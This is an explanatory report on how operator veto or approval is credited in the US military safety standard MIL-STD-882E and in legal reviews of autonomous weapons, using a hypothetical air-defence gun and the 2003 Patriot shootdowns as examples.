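# Human intervention in the safety analysis and legal review of autonomous weapons

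## What it means to rely on a human operator

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and applies force to targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles and other projectiles, and nearly all of them have an operator who supervises them and can intervene. Human intervention here means any human act after activation that approves, stops or changes what the weapon does. Safety engineers must assess how likely the weapon is to hit something it should not, and military lawyers must decide whether a state may lawfully field it. Both may reach a different conclusion if they assume the operator will catch the weapon's errors.

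States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, as Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac noted in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The working definitions are similar, though. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy, classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator input, even if an operator can override it.

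The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses much the same definition in its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, and explains how the weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and a match with a stored "target profile" triggers the strike. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. This does not require artificial intelligence; a landmine fits the ICRC's description, though the American directive excludes mines.

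### Two weapons, and where a person can still act

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as a warship's last layer of defence against missiles. It first went to sea in 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), it searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and assesses whether it has destroyed them, all on its own. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft and holds 1,550, so a full magazine would last about 20 seconds of continuous fire.

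The operator can run the gun in two modes. In manual mode, the system identifies a threat and displays a recommendation to fire, and the operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer program selects and engages the threat, leaving the operator only a manual override to break off the engagement. A human can act after activation in either mode, but the jobs are quite different, and calling the gun "supervised" does not distinguish them.

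A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it has a target and then dives into it. The operator's chances to intervene depend on the radio link and on what the armed force has chosen to allow. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a wide range of cases. The Israeli Harpy could detect and attack enemy radars on its own as early as the 1990s. Operators of earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 largely piloted the weapon and gave up control only at the final dive, although its guidance could keep pursuing a chosen target after the link had failed. The maker of the Altius drones has marketed them as having a supervisor who can intervene, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each attack. The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, is at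 the far end of the range and can reportedly find, select and attack targets where jamming has cut off all radio control.

People who write about these weapons usually classify such arrangements by where the human stands in a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, the machine does not attack until a person has chosen or approved the target. With a human on the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation. In the Pentagon's terms, "semi-autonomous" weapons, which may engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, roughly match the in-the-loop case, and "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons match the on-the-loop case.

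American policy requires that the design of autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify what those levels are. Horowitz (2025), who had been the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does.

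In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt five levels of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, a human selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them. At the third, a program selects the target and a human must approve the attack. At the fourth, a program selects and attacks, but a human can abort. At the fifth, the program does everything after activation. The step from the third level to the fourth matters most here, because it replaces approval, meaning consent without which the machine does not act, with override or veto, meaning the power to stop something the machine would otherwise carry out.

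### What a safety analysis is for

The American military's standard for safety analysis is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), which the department amended in 2023. SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, quotes the standard's definition of a hazard in its *System Safety* as "a real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an unplanned event or series of events that results in death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. For example, if an air-defence gun's software classifies a friendly helicopter as a missile, the misclassification is a hazard, and shooting the helicopter down would be a mishap.

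A mishap must be unplanned, so a weapon that hits the enemy missile it was meant to destroy has not caused one. The American directive calls the harm that worries a safety analyst an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its work, so a gun that never fires would not meet the requirement.

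The safety analysis starts with a list of hazards. For each one, the analysts estimate how severe and how probable a mishap would be, which together give the risk. They then look for mitigations, which are measures credited with making a mishap less likely or less severe. The team aims to eliminate the hazard. If it can't, it estimates and records the risk reduction it expects from each possible measure, as AcqNotes' *System Safety*, a guide to Pentagon procurement, describes. The team later has to verify the reduction. Someone with the proper authority has to accept the remaining risk in writing before the system goes ahead.

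The credit given to a mitigation matters because the official who signs accepts the risk as calculated after that credit is deducted. If the analysts lower their risk estimate because they expect an operator to notice a wrong target and stop the gun, and the operator does this half as often as they assumed, the official has accepted a larger risk than the calculated one.

### What the law asks

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Under its rule of distinction, the parties must distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions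 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and limit civilian harm. Once attackers can see that a target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, they must do what they can to cancel or suspend the attack.

A supervising operator's clearest legal role is to carry out that duty to cancel or suspend. The ICRC holds that, because nobody picks the individual target, the commander must judge when activating the weapon whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it will be active. But it also holds that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions alone. It therefore wants designs that let a user monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time, and it argues that the rule of precautions may in some circumstances oblige a commander to choose a weapon that permits this over one that does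 not.

In a legal review, a state checks before a weapon enters service whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the treaty duty to do so. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, which for a supervised weapon usually includes a supervisor.

How much an operator matters legally depends on how IHL is interpreted. Boulanin and colleagues found that IHL contains no general rule on how much human involvement it requires. Some states and experts think it regulates only effects, so any combination of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. On this reading, an operator matters only insofar as they change the outcome. Others think IHL also requires humans to make certain judgements, so even a perfectly reliable machine might not meet its requirements on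 its own.

### Barrier or controller

An analyst can treat the operator as a mitigation or as a controlling element. In the first approach, the analyst studies the machine, treats its errors as the hazard, and counts the operator as the last barrier between an error and a mishap, with a figure or grade for how often that barrier works. In the second, the operator is a part of the system whose action decides whether force is applied, so the weapon cannot be analysed without them. The analyst then has to ask what the operator can see, how long they have, what they believe the machine is doing, and how they might make matters worse, such as by approving a wrong target or stopping a shot that would have saved the ship.

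This distinction is analytical, and the official texts do not set the two labels against each other. The American safety standard ranks software by its authority over a hazard, the directive refers to "human judgment", and diplomats at the United Nations talks speak of the "type and degree of human–machine interaction". Still, both ideas appear in those texts, sometimes a few lines apart. The Department of Defense glossary defines an operator-supervised weapon by the operator's ability to intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including after a weapon failure, which makes the operator a barrier. The same glossary also treats the operator as a part that can fail, since it lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure.

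Amoroso and Tamburrini arrive at the same two ideas from ethics. They want human control to work as a "fail-safe" against breaches of IHL, which is what a barrier does. They also want it to ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property, and a barrier that is idle most of the time would not obviously do that. Even so, they think a veto might be enough for guns like the Phalanx that defend ships or sites with people in them.

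A useful test is what the weapon does if the human does nothing. If it does not fire, each attack needs a human act, and the operator is a controlling element, whatever the paperwork calls them. If it does fire, the machine can carry out the attack alone, and the operator reduces the risk only when they notice the error, decide to act, and act in time. The answer can differ between modes or phases of use of the same weapon. A later section states the test formally.

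| Weapon and mode | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|
| Phalanx, manual mode | The gun does not fire |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | The gun engages the target |
| Altius, as its maker's chief executive described its use | No attack takes place |
| Switchblade 600, earlier versions, after an operator has chosen a target | The munition can keep pursuing it, even without a link |
| V2U, as reported, under jamming | The munition can select and attack a target |

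The test identifies only the default, and a good default does not guarantee a good decision. An operator who approves every recommendation within a second is a controlling element, but may be a very poor one. The analyst still has to study an operator who holds a veto, because someone has to find out whether the veto works. Doing nothing can also be the more harmful choice. A Phalanx in manual mode with nobody at the panel will not shoot down a friendly aircraft, but it will not shoot down an incoming missile either, which is the main reason for having an automatic mode.

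The test does show how little an operator's silence reveals under a veto. The gun receives no input if the operator has looked at the target and is content to let it fire, if the operator is dealing with a different alarm, or if the operator is pressing the button but the signal is not getting through.

Suppose a navy accepts an automatic gun for service because an operator can break off any engagement, and its analysts expect the operator to stop nine wrong engagements in ten. They therefore record a tenth of the risk the gun would pose without an operator. If the operator is distracted one night, or the cable to the control panel fails, the risk is ten times the recorded figure, even though the gun's radar, software and error rate are the same as on the day it was approved. The gun was acceptable only because the operator could intervene, and that depends on conditions outside the gun.

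The manufacturer of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, states that a human operator performs its strikes from start to finish, but the drone may have attacked without an operator's control in Libya. A 2021 United Nations report described its use there against retreating forces without a data link between operator and munition, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this. Designers can plan for a lost link. An earlier version of the American directive required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform not select new targets if its communications failed. A gun on automatic, by contrast, continues to attack unless its operator stops it.

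Under the current directive, some weapons may skip a review by senior Pentagon officials partly because an operator supervises them. They include guns and missiles that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles in "time-critical or saturation attacks". These attacks also give the operator the least time to look at each target.

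## How the US military safety standard credits human intervention

Under the US military safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, an operator can affect both the ordinary risk estimate and how closely engineers must examine a weapon's software. A table sets the required level of software examination, based partly on whether anyone can step in before the software does harm. The same operator can greatly lower the risk estimate without changing that level.

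The version in force is the 2012 text with Change 1, which the Department of Defense issued on 27 September 2023. The amendments that Hales (2023) lists in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* add civilian harm to the standard's aims and definitions, make minor edits elsewhere, and leave the software tables unchanged. The Pentagon's action plan on civilian harm, which prompted the change, had called for safety reviews to cover features such as a pre-planned abort after launch, but no amendment Hales lists requires one. A working group has since found 62 gaps in the standard. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, expected a successor, MIL-STD-882F, to follow if the responsible council approved it. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May, still cites the E version.

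DeLuca and Vega (2024) point out in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* that a Pentagon instruction requires a programme's lead systems engineer to apply the standard's method. When a contract cites the standard but names no specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements bind the contractor. The appendices, which contain some of the most explicit passages about operators, are guidance.

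### How an operator lowers the estimated risk

For each hazard, analysts choose a severity category and a probability level. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone, cause a permanent total disability, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. The other two categories, marginal and negligible, cover lesser injuries and losses.

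A matrix in MIL-STD-882E assigns a risk level to each combination of severity and probability. The numerical ranges below come from an appendix and are only examples, but a programme must document whatever numbers it uses.

| Probability level | Example range | Catastrophic mishap | Critical mishap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High |
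| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious |
| Remote | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium |
| Improbable | Below 1 in 1 million | Medium | Medium |

A hypothetical air defence gun illustrates how much the standard credits an operator. The gun's software classifies radar tracks, and the hazard is that it misclassifies a friendly helicopter as a missile. The gun could have a veto design, in which it fires 8 seconds after classification unless the operator stops it, or an approval design, in which it fires only if the operator consents.

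Suppose that the veto gun, with nobody supervising it, has a 5 in 1,000 chance of shooting down a friendly helicopter during its service life. The mishap is catastrophic and its probability is occasional, so the risk is High. If the analysts expect the operator to stop nine in ten wrong engagements, the chance falls to 0.5 in 1,000, which is remote, and the risk becomes Serious. The boundary between occasional and remote is 1 in 1,000, so the operator has to stop more than 80 per cent of wrong engagements to lower the risk level. An operator who stops half of them reduces the chance to 2.5 in 1,000, and the risk is still High.

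The standard's sixth probability level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. A hazard cannot be assigned this level on the basis of doctrine, training, warnings or protective equipment. Analysts can therefore credit an operator with making a mishap less likely, but not with eliminating the hazard.

### Where an override falls in the order of preference

The standard ranks the ways to reduce a risk in decreasing order of effectiveness. Engineers should move down the list only when the options above are not feasible or not sufficient. With examples for the gun, the order is:

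1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design, such as a mount that cannot point into the corridor that friendly helicopters use.
2. Alter the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, for instance with a radar that confuses helicopters and missiles less often.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as an interlock that blocks firing when the target's transponder returns a friendly code.
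4. Add warning devices, such as an alarm before the gun fires.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment, such as a drill for checking flight plans.

The standard has no separate entry for human override. A stop button depends on three of the existing entries, and all three must work for the gun to stop. The circuit that interrupts firing is an engineered feature, and the alarm that alerts the operator is a warning device. The operator relies on training and procedures to recognise a helicopter and to know when to press the button.

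A veto is better understood as a warning that relies on training, with a button and circuit to carry out the decision, than as an engineered feature. The standard describes engineered features as ones that "actively interrupt the mishap sequence". The transponder interlock does that unaided, whereas the button does it only after a person has noticed the error and decided to act. The standard also cautions against relying on procedures and training alone where a mishap would be catastrophic or critical. That caution doesn't rule out a veto, because the button and the alarm are hardware, but an instruction to "monitor the gun" would be a poor safeguard without them.

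One of the appendices gives the operator more credit. Its example criteria rate a software defect by the number of barriers that remain after it occurs, and they count an independent "interlock or human action" as equivalent barriers. Suppose a defect makes the gun classify a helicopter as a missile. The risk is High if no barrier remains, Serious if the operator's veto is the only barrier, and Medium if there is also a transponder interlock. The veto and the interlock each lower the risk by one level, even though the order of preference puts training two places below engineered features. The operator's reliability does not affect the count, provided that their action works and is independent of the defect. The veto would not be independent if the operator saw only the software's own label, "missile".

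### How the standard ranks software

Analysts can often estimate how frequently a mechanical part fails from records of similar parts. The standard rejects this method for software because programs are usually specific to one application and past failures are a poor guide. It requires analysts to consider how severe a mishap could be and how much control the software has over the hardware. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a presentation from the year the standard appeared, traces this approach to a US armed services handbook and to AOP-52, NATO's guidance on the safety of munitions software.

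Analysts assign each safety-related function one of five software control categories, so the classifier, firing timer and operator's display in a single gun may fall into different categories.

| Category | What the software does | Scope for intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause harm | "Without the possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention by a control entity" |
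| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, or displays information on which an operator must act at once to prevent a mishap | For control software, time for planned detection and intervention by "independent safety mechanisms"; for displays, a planned response by the operator |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands to such hardware, or generates information for safety-critical decisions | For commands, "requiring a control entity to complete the command function"; in both cases, redundant and independent protection against each hazardous condition |
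| 4. Influential | Gives the operator information for safety-related decisions | The operator need not act to avoid a mishap |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls such hardware nor supplies safety information | None needed |

The safety standard's category names are misleading because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the same terms but classifies weapons by who selects the target. The veto gun is autonomous under the directive, but its firing software is semi-autonomous under the standard if someone can detect an error and intervene in time. Conversely, a missile that homes on a target an operator has chosen is semi-autonomous under the directive, but its guidance software may belong in category 1 (autonomous) if nobody can recall the missile after launch.

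Under the standard's definitions, a human supervisor moves the gun's software from category 1 to category 2 only if three conditions are met. The detection and intervention must be "predetermined", so the designers must have planned what the operator will look for and do. The operator must have time for both. The safety mechanisms must also be independent of the software they guard against.

Independence is the hardest condition for this gun to meet. The standard describes a category 2 system as one that detects faults and alerts the control entity to the need for action. The software often cannot detect a misclassification as a fault. The gun can pass every self-test and raise no fault alarm while labelling a helicopter as a missile. The operator can catch the error only with information from another source, such as a transponder reply, a second radar or a camera.

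The definitions do not give a minimum number of seconds. For displays, the 2012 text seems to state the condition backwards: the time available "does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response. Read literally, this would put a display in category 2 only if the operator had just enough time or too little. The drafters presumably meant that the time required must not exceed the time available.

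### The invented gun in the matrix

A second matrix combines the control category with severity to give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, meaning the minimum analysis and testing the software must receive. At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. At index 4 only safety-specific testing remains, and at index 5 the standard requires no safety work once engineers have confirmed that the software doesn't affect safety. The index does not measure risk, so a gun with index 1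 software may be quite safe, but the programme has to do more to show it.

To categorize the veto gun's firing software, the analyst compares the 8 seconds before firing with the time the operator needs to intervene. Suppose the operator takes 2 seconds to notice the alert, 5 to compare the track with other information, 3 to decide, and 1 to press the button and stop the gun. The total is 11 seconds, so the veto comes too late and the software is in category 1. If a better console cut the comparison and the decision to 2 seconds each, the total would be 7 seconds, and the software could move to category 2, provided it met the other conditions.

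The margin in the better case is only one second, so if 7 seconds is an average, operators will often need more than 8. The definitions don't specify whether "time" refers to an average operator, a slow one, or one handling four tracks at once, and the category may depend on which is meant.

In the approval design, the operator has to complete the firing command, as category 3 requires. Category 3 also requires redundant and independent mechanisms that protect against each hazardous condition, and more than one source of the safety information. An approval button beside a single screen that displays the software's own label would not meet these conditions. That design would fit category 2 most closely, and the index for a catastrophic mishap would return to 1.

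The table below adds a critical hazard. The gun might mistake a friendly drone for a missile. The drone is worth $4 million and is flying over empty sea, so nobody could be hurt.

| Design | Control category | Friendly helicopter (catastrophic) | Friendly drone (critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto, too little time | 1 | Index 1: requirements, architecture, design and code | Index 1: requirements, architecture, design and code |
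| Veto, enough time, independent detection | 2 | Index 1: requirements, architecture, design and code | Index 2: requirements, architecture and design |
| Approval, with redundant protection | 3 | Index 2: requirements, architecture and design | Index 3: requirements and architecture |

All six cases also require in-depth safety testing. For the helicopter, making a useless veto usable leaves the index at 1, so the software needs the same analysis. Only requiring human approval raises the index to 2, which removes the code analysis. For the drone, each step towards human control raises the index by one, and a usable veto is enough to remove the code analysis.

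Code analysis takes substantial work. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide to carrying out the standard's software tasks, makes it a separate process with its own step for software at the highest level of rigor. A programme that skips it at index 1 must record the software's contribution to risk as High, and the programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of that risk. Code analysis isn't required at index 2, so skipping it there has no such consequence.

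A usable veto can add to the safety work. The standard's definition of a safety-critical item includes anything a programme may use to mitigate a catastrophic or critical hazard. Once the analysts rely on the operator to save the helicopter, the alert display, the button and the link between the button and the gun all become safety-critical. A display whose failure would let the mishap happen is category 2 software, so it too has an index of 1.

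Engineers examine the classifier less closely when a person must approve each shot. This is harder to defend, because that person may be relying on the classifier. Less scrutiny is reasonable if a second sensor regularly exposes the classifier's mistakes. But if operators tend to approve whatever the system recommends, the programme has dropped a check on the software for little benefit.

### Consent, takeover and abort in the 2021 guide

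The standard uses the term "control entity" without defining it. The Department of Defense defines it in the *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which supplements the standard for drones, robotic vehicles and other unmanned systems. The guide replaced the department's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) and contains 36 precepts for managing, operating and designing such systems. The precepts are recommendations, but a programme that departs from one should record its reasons, and the official who accepts the risk should review the effect.

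Under the 2021 guide, a control entity is "a human or software" that has authority to control the system's functions. A command entity, which must be human, grants this authority and can withdraw it. An "operator" is a human control entity. If analysts apply the guide's definition of a control entity to the standard's software matrix, a second program that approves each shot could be the control entity that completes the firing command. The firing software might then qualify for category 3 and its lower index with nobody watching. The system would still need a human commander, but the commander can delegate control before the engagement starts.

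Under the precept on firing, which is similarly flexible, weapons should fire only with human consent, or with the consent of a control entity combined with criteria that the operator set or verified beforehand. The guide states a preference for human control, yet one of its examples treats the launch of the system as a checkpoint that can count as authorisation to fire. In that case, the person consents by activating the weapon and need not do anything more before it fires. Under another, stricter precept, autonomous functions should engage only targets that an authorised human has defined in advance, and software may not take over the selection of human targets without a senior-level review. Here the guide relies on the 2012 version of the directive on autonomous weapons, which the Department of Defense replaced in 2023.

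One technical recommendation is that firing should require at least two independent messages, one to arm and one to fire, sent in the right order and each resulting from a separate action by the control entity. The approval gun's operator can send both, but the veto gun's operator sends nothing when the gun fires. The veto gun would therefore not satisfy the recommendation with a human as the control entity. It could do so only if software filled that role and sent the messages.

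Under the precepts on takeover and abort, the operator should be able to take control "as appropriate and feasible" and to abort the mission "if appropriate and feasible". The Department of Defense accepts that takeover may be impossible in some situations or environments. This is realistic, since a commander may need a weapon that keeps working when an enemy jams its radio link. These qualifications are safe only if analysts put the software in category 1 wherever nobody can abort in time, and do not lower the risk estimate because there is an operator.

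Other parts of the guide are firmer. The system should never override a human request to regain control, and the design should include an abort function that puts the system into a safe state. The abort function should be separate from the AI software, and may need its own command path so that one failure cannot disable both. One example of an abort switch requires two actions in a fixed order. This helps prevent an accidental abort during an attack, but it also uses some of the operator's 8 seconds.

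### Can a person be a "deterministic checkpoint"?

The guide introduces the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a way to contain software whose behaviour is hard to predict. At a checkpoint, the control entity may review what the software plans to do. The control entity can then intervene in a supervised autonomous system, or give or withhold approval in a semi-autonomous one. The checkpoint can be a person or a simple, well-tested program. The guide models such a program on a published standard for unmanned aircraft, in which a safety program monitors a complex function and switches to a predictable recovery function when the aircraft leaves safe limits.

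Elsewhere the guide describes a deterministic function as one that "always provides the same output for the same input". People do not behave like this. Two operators may judge the same track differently, and one operator may judge it differently at the end of a long night. The guide recommends implementing checkpoints as deterministic software because engineers can then verify and validate them, but nobody can verify an operator's judgement in that way. The guide is also inconsistent about whether human oversight is deterministic. One passage counts it as a kind of deterministic checkpoint, while another recommends deterministic checkpoints for functions where human oversight is not feasible. The guide also recommends that the system should detect when the control entity's performance is degrading, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the entity's behaviour is fixed.

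A narrower version of the claim is defensible. In the approval design, the mechanism that requires the operator's consent can be deterministic even though the operator isn't. Engineers can test that the gun never fires without a valid consent message, and the result holds regardless of who the operator is or how tired they are. This establishes that a wrong engagement requires a human act, but it doesn't measure how often operators will consent to one.

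The veto design provides less assurance than the approval design. Engineers can test that the gun stops whenever a stop signal arrives within 8 seconds. If no signal arrives, the countdown always ends in firing, so the software passes the checkpoint whether or not anyone has reviewed its plan. The safety analysis would be more accurate if it described the approval design as a deterministic gate with a fallible person at it, and the veto design as a timer that a fallible person can interrupt.

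### Credit before measurement

The standard lets a programme field a weapon whose operator has only a veto. The programme can record a lower risk because of that veto, and can do less software analysis if the possible mishap is critical rather than catastrophic. With approval, it can do less analysis even if people could die.

A critic could object that the programme takes this credit before anyone has measured what the operator can do. Engineers assign control categories when they analyse the system's functions, and the standard's guidance recommends settling the resulting software work early in development. At that stage the console may exist only as a drawing, and "enough time" is a designer's estimate. The standard's software requirements mention re-evaluating the categories only when older software becomes part of a larger combination of systems, and not when a trial shows that operators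 are slower than expected.

The standard requires enough time for a human to intervene, independence from the faulty software, and verification. A veto that comes too late leaves the software in category 1, and an operator who depends on the faulty software is not an independent safeguard. A programme must verify that each mitigation it selects is in place and validate that it works. The guidance treats insufficient evidence about software as a risk in its own right. If mishap reports or user feedback show, after the weapon enters service, that a risk is higher than recorded, the responsible official must accept the revised risk.

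How far this answers the objection depends on what counts as validation. The standard allows analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection, so a programme may validate a veto without a realistic trial. A diagram in the guidance lists all four as means of verifying hardware, but lists technical manuals and training as the means of verifying the operator. The guidance does include demonstrations, tests and human factors engineering among the usual safety activities. A training record shows that operators have learned when to press the button, but it can't show how often they will press it within 8 seconds when several tracks appear at once.

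The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, states that the department's models and measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet "comprehensive or mature". It also warns that when a system acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designers, developers and testers.

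The objection therefore applies strongly to a lower risk estimate that rests on an untested operator, and to the reduced code analysis for the approval design. It has little force against the index for a veto over a lethal hazard, because the veto does not lower that index. A cautious programme could keep the veto gun's firing software in category 1 until trials with operators justify a change. This would add no analysis for the helicopter hazard, because its index is 1 in either category, but it would require the code analysis for the drone hazard.

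### Learned software

The standard's software tasks assume that engineers can trace behaviour from requirements through design to code. Engineers may not be able to do this for a classifier that has learned from examples. Green, presenting in a personal capacity in October 2023, noted that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on AI or machine learning, and the previous month's amendments had added none. On its system safety web page, the Department of Defense calls further development of the practice "imperative" because of autonomy, AI and the growing volume of software.

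The 2021 guide is still the most detailed American guidance on this subject. It predicts that the existing level-of-rigor tasks will become insufficient for autonomous functions as software grows larger and more complex. Engineers may have no specification to verify a learned function against, and no finite amount of testing is sure to reveal every outcome. Training can also introduce biases unknown to users and testers. Even so, the guide says that adding AI to a system does not reduce the rigor the standard requires. If a system in service learns something that could affect a safety function, it should not act on what it learned until engineers have validated the change.

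One of its remedies is for designers to set limits on how uncertain a model's output may be. When an output falls outside them, the system should reject it and can pass the decision to a person. The gun's operator would then receive the tracks that the software classified with the least certainty, and would have only seconds to classify them more accurately. The remedy also does not catch confident errors. If the software labeled a helicopter a missile with high confidence, the output would be within the limits and the countdown would begin as usual.

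The matrix is also less useful for learned software. For a lethal hazard, index 1 adds only analysis of the code to what index 2 requires. But most of a neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights set in training, and the code that runs the network may be short and correct even if the network confuses helicopters with missiles. Engineers would learn little about the error that matters most from reading that code. The programme would therefore avoid little real scrutiny by requiring the operator's approval instead of allowing a veto, and index 1 would add little assurance. Safety would depend much more on testing, on limits that conventional software can enforce, and on what the operator can see from a source other than the network.

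## Patriot in 2003, the Boeing 737 MAX, and tests of human supervisors

Engineers can credit an operator with catching a weapon's errors even if no one has measured how often operators catch them. Accidents provide some evidence on whether operators perform as assumed. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot units shot down two friendly jets after mistaking them for missiles. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after their pilots did not respond to a software failure in the way the aircraft's hazard assessment had assumed they would. Psychologists have also tested people directly by giving them an automated aid and making it fail.

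### Patriot's two modes

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes its two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator authorises it, which is an approval design. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts it, so the operator has only a veto. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

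Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and similar systems. He traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and busier airspace, where mistaken identity is much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode at all.

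That changed with the Gulf War of 1991, because ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complicated for an operator to direct. Crews fought Iraqi Scud missiles in automatic mode, and the Army came to trust it, despite anecdotes about close calls with friendly aircraft. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. In 1992 Hawley summarised the known problems of supervising automation in an unpublished paper on air defence. A member of the team that later investigated the 2003 shootdowns told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

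### The Tornado

In 2003 Patriot's mission was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. But the system could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning from Iraq and had begun its descent towards a base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

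The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and the lack of a friendly identification signal. The descending Tornado met these criteria, which covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide rather than only the narrower known threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew's radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

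The crew had one independent check, identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground unit sends a signal and a friendly aircraft replies with a code. It failed for two reasons. The battery could interrogate the encrypted code, Mode 4, but the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that produced no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded those codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air.

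The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused their training on generic threats instead of false alarms. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

It is not entirely clear whether the crew approved this shot or failed to stop it. The Ministry of Defence lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but uses the word to mean that the battery was cut off from headquarters. It also writes that the crew "launched the missile", which suggests a human act, but it does not name the firing mode. Hawley, however, attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board describes the operating protocol as "largely automatic".

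The mode matters because it changes the effect of hesitation. In semi-automatic mode, a crew that did nothing for another half minute might have saved the Tornado. In automatic mode, the system would have fired unless the crew deliberately stopped it, against their training and with a missile apparently heading for them. US Central Command found that the crew had followed the existing rules and procedures in "perceived self-defense", as DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported, and found no negligence.

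### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the engagement software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, this added an approval step to a system designed to fire unless an operator vetoed it.

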